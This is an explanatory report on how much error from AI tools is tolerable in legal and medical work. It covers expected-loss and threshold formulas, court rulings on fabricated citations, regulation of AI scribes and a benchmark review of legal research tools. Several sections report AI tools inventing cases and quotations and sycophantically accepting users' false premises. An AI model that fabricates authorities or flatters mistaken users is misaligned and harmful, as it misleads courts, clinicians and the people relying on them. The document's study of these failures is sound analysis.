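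Using the system is worthwhile on average if the expected loss is smaller than the benefit, such as the value of the time saved after subtracting the time spent on checking. Solving for p gives the error tolerance, the highest error rate at which use is still justified:

tolerable p = benefit ÷ (n × (1 − d) × C)

The figures in the next table are invented to show how the formula behaves. None of them is an estimate of real costs or detection rates.

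| Task (illustrative) | Items, n | Benefit per use | Errors caught, d | Cost of a missed error, C | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorm of legal arguments | 10 | $50 | 90% | $100 | 50%, or 1 in 2 |
| First draft for a colleague | 30 | $500 | 80% | $500 | 17%, or 1 in 6 |
| Filed brief | 30 | $500 | 90% | $20,000 | 0.83%, or 1 in 120 |
| Drug dose | 1 | $5 | 90% | $500,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

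On these numbers, the same system could be excellent for brainstorming and unusable for prescribing, because the tolerable error rates differ by a factor of 5,000. A system with a 1.23% error rate would be well within the tolerance for a first draft. But for a filed brief, its expected loss would be 30 × 0.0123 × 0.1 × $20,000, or $738, more than the $500 it saves.

The firm could fix that with better review instead of a better model. If reviewers caught 95% of errors instead of 90%, half as many would get through and the expected loss would fall to $369. At an error rate of 6.57%, reviewers would have to catch nearly 99% for the firm to break even. The extra checking also takes time, and if it used up $150 of the $500, the brief at 1.23% would fall back below break-even.

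### Severity, reversibility and detection

A single average cost is a crude summary when errors differ greatly in severity. Suppose 2% of a system's citations give the wrong page, which costs $50 each time, and 0.2% refer to invented cases, which costs $20,000 each time. In an unchecked brief with 30 citations, the page errors cost $30 on average and the invented cases $1,200. The invented cases are a tenth as common but account for 98% of the loss. It is therefore better to calculate the loss for each type of error separately and add the results.

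Counting only serious errors can make an answer-level error rate much lower. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results for the reasoning version of GPT-5 on real ChatGPT conversations. About 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim. Its responses averaged about seven and a half claims each, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one error of any size. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any error, and tested the models on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on that test, but its rate isn't comparable with the 4.8%.

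Reversibility matters because many errors cause harm only after a delay. A lawyer who finds a false citation in a draft can delete it, and one who finds it after filing can still withdraw it and apologise, which the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* failed to do promptly. A nurse who has injected ten times the right dose may have only minutes to respond. The cost C should therefore be an average over both corrected and uncorrectable errors.

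The detection rate also depends on the type of error. Anyone with a case-law database can discover that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* does not exist. No such database can expose an invented "lungs clear" in a clinical note, and only someone who was in the room can correct it. If the errors that are hardest to notice are also the most harmful, a calculation that uses the average detection rate and the average harm per error will understate the total harm.

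### Who bears the loss

The person who decides to use the system often gets the benefit, while other people deal with the errors. Liu and colleagues point out that when the filing side does not check its citations, the work passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. A law firm that counts only its own possible fines will therefore tolerate too high an error rate. If a false citation costs the firm $5,000 on average and costs everyone else $15,000, the tolerable rate for the filed brief in the table is 3.3% when only the firm's costs are counted and 0.83% when everyone's are.

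In medicine, the clinic saves the doctor's time and the patient takes most of the risk. The calculation should also include any gains to patients, such as shorter waits or a doctor who looks at them instead of a keyboard. But the average gain to all patients does not compensate the one who received the wrong drug, and adding up benefits and harms cannot settle whether that is fair.

### The treatment threshold

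Doctors have had a version of this calculation since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before starting treatment. Let P be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is better on average when

P × B > (1 − P) × H

which rearranges to

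P > H ÷ (B + H) = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Untreated malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before giving chemotherapy.

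The same calculation applies to relying on a machine's output. In the example of the filed brief, each correct citation saves about $17. Reviewers miss one in ten wrong citations, and each missed one costs $20,000, so a wrong citation costs $2,000 on average. The accuracy threshold is therefore 2,000 ÷ 2,017, or 99.17%, which allows an error rate of 0.83%, the same as in the table.

People can disagree about the threshold without either being mistaken. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease:

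threshold = weight × harm of treatment ÷ (share of bad outcomes prevented × risk of a bad outcome without treatment)

Suppose 25% of people with a disease develop complications, and a drug prevents 80% of those complications but causes serious bleeding in 2% of the patients who take it. A patient who considers bleeding as bad as the complications should accept the drug once the probability of having the disease reaches 10%. If the patient considers bleeding twice as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. Likewise, a client facing prison and a client disputing an invoice could reasonably tolerate different error rates from the same legal software.

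### The barge and the burden of checking

American negligence law has a formula of its own, from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, struck a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have saved it, but the attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. Judge Learned Hand named three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if

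B < P × L

The owner had to bear part of the loss, because it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours.

For an AI-drafted brief, the precaution is looking up each citation. Suppose that takes five minutes and costs $20. If a citation has a 1.23% chance of being false and a false one costs $20,000, P × L is $246, so the lawyer should look it up. At these costs, the check is worthwhile unless fewer than one citation in 1,000 is false.

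Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now name after him. Economists usually compare the cost of a little more care with the further loss it prevents. The distinction helps in deciding how many times to check. If a reader catches 90% of false citations, the first reading prevents $221 of expected loss per citation. A second reader who catches 90% of the remainder prevents another $22, barely more than the $20 it costs. A third would prevent about $2 of loss.

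Hand put no numbers into the formula. He used the algebra to clarify the idea and wrote that there could be no general rule, because the danger varies with the weather and how crowded the harbour is. He also considered the burden of taking precautions, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Requiring doctors to listen again to every recorded consultation would prevent many errors, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an AI scribe.

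### When a system should decline to answer

The same reasoning can apply inside the system, question by question. Under the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for AI tests, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) times what a right one earns, so the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. Pauker and Kassirer's formula leads to the same threshold. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of t ÷ (1 − t), it gives

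H ÷ (B + H) = (t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ (1 ÷ (1 − t)) = t

A law firm or hospital would normally start from the cost. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is

t = c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrong answer is nine times as bad, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a universal test but weaker for a hospital choosing software for one task, because the hospital knows the task and who will use the answers.

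Even a rough estimate of the harm from a wrong answer can be enough to choose between two models. In the earlier comparison on short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers per 100 questions than its GPT-5-mini, but also 56 more wrong ones. o4-mini is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth of the benefit from a right one.

Researchers now put the rule into prompts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instructs a model to answer only if its probability of being correct is above a stated threshold, and otherwise to return "IDK". In the prompt's two examples, the model should name the capital of France but decline to say what whole number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday.

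A model may not follow the rule even when its instructions state it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, a freely downloadable model from Google. With no stated threshold, the model tended to decline to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the instructions set a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its own confidence too little weight. Its confidence had to rise by ten points to offset a rise of about 6.6 points in the threshold. Newer and larger models may do better, but a firm should test this before relying on the instruction.

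The rule also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. If a model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, a 90% threshold will let through many answers that the model should have withheld. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after pretraining but can lose that calibration in later training.

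### Where the calculation fails

C is usually the hardest input to find. There is no standard dollar figure for false citations, which have led to anything from a warning to the loss of a case, and putting one on a patient's injury is contentious even with good data. Doctors still face this problem half a century after Pauker and Kassirer. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts.

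A user who cannot estimate the cost of a missed error can calculate the break-even cost instead. With the illustrative benefit of $500, 30 citations, a 1.23% error rate and a 90% detection rate, the brief breaks even when a missed false citation costs about $13,500. The lawyer then only has to judge whether the real cost is higher or lower than that, which is easier than naming an exact figure. If the plausible range runs from $2,000 to $200,000, the user cannot settle the question with this calculation, and picking a number in the middle would hide that uncertainty.

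It is also easy to count the same outcome twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic treatment threshold fails when the disease is defined partly by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because that outcome then enters both the probability and the cost. Calculations with AI error rates can have the same flaw. Suppose one wrong dose in ten injures a patient and each injury costs $5 million. If p is the rate of all wrong doses, C is the average cost per wrong dose, $500,000. If p includes only the doses that caused injury, C is $5 million. Multiplying the rate of injuries by $500,000 would understate the loss tenfold, and multiplying the rate of all wrong doses by $5 million would overstate it tenfold.

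Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem because their frequency is hard to estimate. An error that costs $10 million once in a million uses has an expected loss of $10 per use, the same as one that costs $100 once in ten uses. A hospital would notice the $100 error within a day and could fix it, but it might use the system for years without seeing the $10 million error. If the $10 million error actually occurred once in 100,000 uses, the expected loss would be $100 per use, and no affordable test would reveal the difference.

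Using an average also assumes that losses are spread over many uses, but a single model can repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise. Suppose software gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, which just meets the tolerance in the table, but all the wrong doses involve one rarely prescribed drug. Every patient who takes that drug is in danger, at every hospital that bought the software, and a doctor who sees the same wrong dose several times may start to think it is right. The formula gives these errors the same expected loss as scattered ones, so a hospital has to look for them by testing uncommon drugs and unusual patients separately, and has to set a hard limit on the doses the software can propose.

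## What courts, professions and health regulators demand

A law firm can choose software based on a tolerable error rate, but it can't use that rate to excuse a false citation. If one of the 30 authorities in a brief doesn't exist, the judge will still ask about it. Health regulators, by contrast, approve products they know will sometimes fail, provided the expected benefit outweighs the risk.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

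In US federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Castel applied in *Mata*. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

Rule 11 therefore doesn't require perfection. A lawyer who reads every case but mistypes a page number has probably complied. Looking up none of the cases violates the rule even if 99% turn out to be real, because the lawyer made no inquiry into any of them. A high average reflects the software's accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the lawyer checked. Skipping the check is rarely reasonable under Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk of going without it.

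In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court announced an amendment that made the state's rule on signatures stricter from 15 June 2026. Signers already represented that, to the best of their knowledge, a document had good grounds. They now also represent, without the "best of knowledge" qualifier, that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Read literally, the new clause means that a lawyer who checks carefully and still misses a false citation has made a false representation. Judges keep some discretion, because they "may" impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case after a hearing.

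The Florida rule also covers people without lawyers, and it doesn't mention AI. It replaced varying local orders that required filers to disclose their use of AI, and courts in the state may no longer impose such requirements. This change seems right, since a false citation misleads a judge whether a chatbot or a person produced it.

False authorities can also spread beyond the case where they first appear. Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his opinion as an exhibit. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both initially loaded the fake decision's full text with its citations hyperlinked, then replaced the text with an image within days.

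### Real cases with invented quotations

The same duty applies when lawyers use specialist legal software. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs by Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing against his sentence for drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool in Westlaw, which drafted the main brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

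The three authorities that troubled the court were real, but the brief's quotations from them were fabricated. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld the increase. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case in which the defendant had supervised nobody, although Anthony had conceded that he was a supervisor. Software that checked only whether each case existed would have missed both the fabricated quotations and the misgrounding.

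Howe admitted the errors promptly and had never faced discipline in a 40-year career. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it, and referred him for possible discipline. It held that lawyers must examine every citation whatever tool they use, and that leaving "staff" to supervise the AI draft was not enough. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The judges cited Magesh and colleagues as support that tools from trusted legal suppliers also make mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study tested older products and not CoCounsel. *Farris* is evidence that CoCounsel could produce such errors in 2025, but one lawyer's briefs cannot show how often it did so.

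Penalties vary a good deal. Six weeks earlier, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a reply brief that she drafted with AI and failed to verify. The court took into account that she was not forthcoming when asked. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach.

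### The English position

The High Court in London recognised much the same duty in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a claim for £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in the claimant's papers did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for the research, and his solicitor had relied on that research.

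Dame Victoria Sharp, giving the court's judgment, held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. This duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor's excuse failed. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document. The court thought she had either done so or deliberately included the false citations, and it did not have to decide which. It found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

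*Ayinde* also extends responsibility to the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms. Sharp wanted them to take practical measures, and warned that courts in future cases would ask whether they had. A firm that buys an AI tool and leaves its juniors to discover the failure rate would have trouble showing that it had taken such measures.

### Legal work that can tolerate some error

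The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's model ethics rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must review AI output used in court filings, including the citations, and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, which allows some tolerance for error.

The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer has read a smaller set of contracts and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, there is no automatic duty to read the rest. This approach accepts that some summaries may be wrong, but the opinion gives no figure for how many or for how large the test should be. If a test of fifty summaries found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for deciding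 which contracts to read first, but not for promising a buyer that none of them contains a certain clause.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, made a similar distinction within a single product. In May 2025 it announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts letters and court documents but may not propose case law, which the regulator called a high-risk area for language models. It also needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

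The regulator in effect set the tolerance for invented cases at zero by removing the task in which they arise. Little was lost, because most small debt claims depend on an invoice and a missed payment, not on precedent. Clients can often spot the remaining errors, such as a wrong amount or date, because they know what the debtor owes. Client approval is a weaker safeguard against legal mistakes, such as suing the wrong company in a group. Catching those depends on the firm's own quality checks, which the regulator also required.

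### When American regulators review medical software

US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh a medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. Software can be a device, but much of the software that advises doctors never undergoes this weighing. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, explains that software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

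- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions sets an accuracy rate. The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional can check the advice, which makes it the medical counterpart of the lawyer's duty to look up a case. Checking takes time as well as expertise. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January revision, says the FDA does regulate software whose recommendations need an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours. Software that lists possible causes of sudden chest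 pain in an emergency department could therefore count as a device, while software that does the same for a slow-growing rash might not.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its 2022 expectation that exempt software would offer a choice of recommendations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now chooses not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is convenient but gives a doctor less to compare. The FDA still worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Cooley complains that the only support the agency cites for this concern is a 2004 article in an aerospace journal.

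MedTech Dive reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI. In August the agency asked for comments on how it should judge generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid based on how far the software acts on its own and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The first dimension affects the detection rate, because nobody is there to catch the mistakes of software that acts by itself. The second is the loss from a missed error in the expected-loss formula.

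The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade-off familiar to drug companies. But the agency has not described how much evidence each part of the grid would require. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it changes no policy, and it does not give hospitals an official error tolerance.

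### Are AI scribes medical devices?

In Britain the answer depends on what the manufacturer intends the scribe to do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out its position on 29 July 2026. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) works through nine examples, including these:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Scribe that summarises a visit for the clinician to review and correct | No |
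| The same scribe, advertised as guiding diagnosis and improving patient outcomes | Yes |
| Scribe with an optional feature that suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Scribe that saves its own notes and orders follow-up tests without review | Yes |

A manufacturer can't escape regulation with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its advertising implies the opposite. The MHRA does not treat a hallucination as a new intended purpose, so an AI scribe does not become a diagnostic device by inventing a diagnosis. The agency still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucinations through design before they rely on warnings.

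For an ordinary scribe, this leaves the clinician as the main safeguard. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving whatever a scribe produces before anyone relies on it for patient care. Clinicians were responsible for their records before AI scribes existed. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, requires them to keep clear and accurate records. In American hospitals that take Medicare patients, the person responsible for the care must authenticate each entry in the record.

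A doctor who signs a note vouches for its accuracy, as a lawyer does with a brief, but the note is harder to check because no database can confirm an entry such as "lungs clear". The errors can also be very small. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped "null" from the result "null demyelination".

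Some doctors think the MHRA relies too heavily on this review. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a scribe that selects what goes into a summary already influences care, and that individual clinicians and hospitals will now bear more responsibility for its errors. Suppliers on the NHS's approved list previously had to register their scribes as devices in the lowest risk class. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* add that doctors have not been trained to judge how accurate these products are.

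The physicians' college has the stronger argument about risk, because two identical scribes will make the same mistakes even if only one maker advertises better diagnoses. British law supports the MHRA, though, because it defines a device by its intended purpose. Registration in the lowest class would also have done little to establish accuracy, since British rules require outside certification only for devices in higher classes. The rules may change, as the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare in October 2026, according to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026).

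### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than either regulator by letting software act without a doctor approving each case. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions. A state office for AI policy can suspend particular rules for such experiments. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excluded controlled substances such as opioids. The system was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for it.

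Politico reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI could handle that class alone. Doctronic had given the state a comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time.

Neither figure shows that the system is safe for renewals. The 99.2% means four disagreements in 500 cases, but those cases were urgent consultations, and we can't tell from a disagreement who was wrong. The 250 reviews are closer to the real task and would probably expose a mistake that occurs once in 50 renewals, but almost certainly not an interaction that endangers one patient in 5,000. Even if doctors found nothing wrong with any of the 250, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals.

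The design still has sensible features. A renewal starts from a decision that a doctor has already made, which leaves less opportunity for fabrication. Counting each class separately keeps a good record with cholesterol drugs from counting as evidence about blood thinners. Whether 250 is enough should depend on the class, because the harm from a wrong renewal differs so much between these two classes. A state can waive only its own rules, so the pilot did not settle whether the software is also a device under federal law, which exempts software that advises professionals.

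### People make mistakes too

Supporters of such pilots make a strong argument that the patient's alternative to software is a tired doctor, or in some places no doctor at all. If a tool makes fewer harmful mistakes than the care people now get, a regulator who keeps it off the market until it is nearly perfect harms the patients the tool would have helped. Nobody sues on behalf of those patients because they are hard to identify.

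Doctors' own error rates are substantial. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults who see a doctor outside hospital experience a diagnostic error each year, or roughly 12 million people. In 2023, David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that doctors miss or misdiagnose, on average, about 11% of cases of dangerous diseases such as strokes, infections and cancers, and that these errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. If a tool cut the error rate from 11% to 8%, 30 more patients in every 1,000 with these diseases would get the right diagnosis.

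Scholars also make citation errors. A 2025 review by Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled studies that compared statements in medical journals with the sources they cited. About 17% of the statements misreported the source, and about half of those errors were serious. A comparable rate for lawyers' briefs is harder to find, although lawyers also made such errors before chatbots.

These figures are good evidence against demanding perfection, but human and AI error rates can be compared directly only if they measure the same kind of error. The medical authors mostly misdescribed real papers, so their 17% is a baseline for misgrounding, not for invented sources. Likewise, most diagnostic errors are missed or delayed diagnoses, whereas an AI scribe can record an examination that never happened. Readers have learned to watch for the kinds of errors people make. An opposing lawyer expects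 a generous reading of a precedent and knows how to answer it, but until recently had little reason to doubt that the precedent existed.

An average error rate can also hide where a tool would help. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that doctors miss about 17.5% of strokes but only 1.5% of heart attacks. Software that missed 5% of each would miss far fewer strokes than doctors do but more than three times as many heart attacks, so a regulator could reasonably approve it for strokes alone.

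Human errors are also more varied. If two doctors each miss 11% of cases independently, both will miss the same case only about 1.2% of the time, which is why second opinions are worth having. Asking the same model twice gives much less protection when it has learned the mistake. Doctors are not fully independent either, since they train from the same textbooks and read each other's notes. If somebody notices a model's error, however, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, while nobody can retrain every doctor in a country overnight.

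The difference courts insist on most is accountability. Howe lost his fee and his client, but no court can discipline CoCounsel. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can assign the responsibility to someone, as the English regulator did with Garfield.Law's solicitors. For competence, the FDA is considering an approach inspired by how human clinicians are "evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, and MedTech Dive mentions exams, supervision and public reporting as the models. The analogy is imperfect, because a model that passes an exam may fail at simpler things the exam left out, which a doctor who passes can usually do.

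Comparing AI's error rate with people's is mostly reasonable for diagnosis. Doctors miss a measurable share of serious diseases, often nobody can look up the right answer at the time, and a tool that misses fewer of the same diseases is worth considering. The comparison doesn't work for court citations, because the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a lawyer using a database, not memory, who can find out in five minutes whether a case exists and what it decided.

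## Measuring errors in AI legal research and drafting

A lawyer can check one citation in five minutes, but a firm choosing software wants to know how many citations will be false. Published error rates for AI in law range from 0.1% to 88%. Part of that range reflects progress, since the highest figure is for a model from 2023. Much of the rest comes from decisions researchers make before marking any answers: what to ask, what to call an error, what to check the answers against, who marks them, and whether to count answers, claims or citations.

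### Choosing the questions

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early figures. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries about those cases to four models from 2023 without search tools. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

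Those averages cover tasks of very different difficulty. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to say yes regardless, and every case in that task was real. Asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another, they were wrong about half the time, no better than chance. The same models would have had a much lower error rate on a test made up mostly of existence questions. Dahl and colleagues wanted to find out how much case law the models had absorbed, so they asked for details, such as the name of the judge, that a lawyer would normally get from a database. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models would answer a lawyer's ordinary questions incorrectly.

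Error rates also vary with the place and the type of law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a law librarian's review, describes a test by Damian Curran and colleagues that set the same legal scenarios in different cities. Three models from 2024 hallucinated 45% of the time when the scenario was in Los Angeles, 55% in London and 61% in Sydney. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the authorities that models cited in essay answers. About 67% of the precedents were false or misquoted, compared with 15% of the laws. A vendor that tests its product only on statutes could therefore report a low error rate that is a poor guide to how the product handles case law.

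Most tests of legal AI also use questions that lawyers have already tidied up. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such tests measure the best a model can do. People without lawyers bury the important facts in a long story, leave some out, and rely on popular beliefs about the law. Lou and Shin cite research in which models silently filled in missing information 41% of the time instead of asking for it. The research was not about law, but it suggests that an error rate measured on bar exam questions is a better guide for a law firm than for a tenant facing eviction.

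### Questions that contain a mistake

Some test questions assume something false, such as "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision?" Ginsburg joined the majority in that case, *Obergefell v. Hodges*. When Magesh and colleagues tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, it accepted a similar premise and added more false information about the case.

Questions like this can raise the error rate because the system has to detect that the premise is false before it can give a useful answer about the law. The wording makes this harder, since the most likely continuation of a question about why a judge dissented is a reason for dissenting. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which can make them agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A search tool doesn't always help, because it looks for documents that match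 the question, and few documents point out that something never happened.

Dahl and colleagues tested whether models would accept false premises by asking about dissents that the named judge never wrote, and by asking what year a case was overruled when it never had been. Most of the models often accepted the premise. Llama 2, the worst model on ordinary questions, did best here, but often only because it denied that a real case or judge existed. Dahl and colleagues counted these false answers as successful rejections of the premise.

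The evidence for commercial tools is more encouraging. Magesh and colleagues included 22 questions with false premises, and the tools answered these more accurately than any other type. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI correctly replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases. Sycophancy contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 3% of Ask Practical Law AI's and none of Westlaw's. LLRX overstates sycophancy's importance in the study by calling it one of four major types of error.

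By contrast, Das and colleagues found that the systems they tested on European law had particular trouble with false premises. This may be because their premises were more believable. One question from Magesh and colleagues asked for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. That premise is easier to reject than the invented public registry in the test by Das and colleagues, which sounds like something a data protection law might require. In a separate experiment on art and research papers, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to decline questions about invented works than about obscure real ones. The paper suggests that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure work, which is enough to prompt a guess.

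The share of false-premise questions in a test can change its result considerably. Suppose a system hallucinates on 50% of these questions and 10% of sound ones. If 11% of the questions have a false premise, as in the test by Magesh and colleagues, the overall hallucination rate is about 14%. If half do, it is 30%.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools. They registered their 202 questions before running the test, so they could not keep only the ones the software got wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 30 about simple facts, and 22 with false premises. Between March and May 2024, the researchers pasted each question into three products and also gave it to GPT-4 without a search tool.

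Under their definition, refusals and correct answers without citations are incomplete, not hallucinated. The last column below leaves them out of the calculation.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

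Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look almost equally reliable by the share of questions on which they hallucinated. But Ask Practical Law AI often couldn't give a complete answer, because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. When it did give one, the answer was about as likely to be false or misgrounded as accurate. Search seemed to reduce hallucinations, since GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions without it, but the products also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

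A vendor can lower its headline error rate by making a tool refuse more often, and some researchers want to penalise that. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that, when asked the question about Ginsburg's dissent, says it cannot discuss the case without a citation. The reply makes no unsupported claim, but it fails part of the proposed marking scheme because it doesn't correct the user's mistake. Penalising refusals is sensible for judging how useful a tool is, but a firm mainly worried about false statements in court would do better to count them separately, as Magesh and colleagues did.

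The vendors disputed the results. Another article on LLRX reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, and that LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The first version of the study also left out Westlaw's main research tool because the researchers had not been able to use it, but they added it within days. Legal AI World, a blog quoted by LLRX, takes these objections seriously but points out that neither company published its own results. That is a fair reply to the claim about internal tests, but the 2024 figures are still out of date. The study covers neither CoCounsel nor LexisNexis's newer tool, Protégé.

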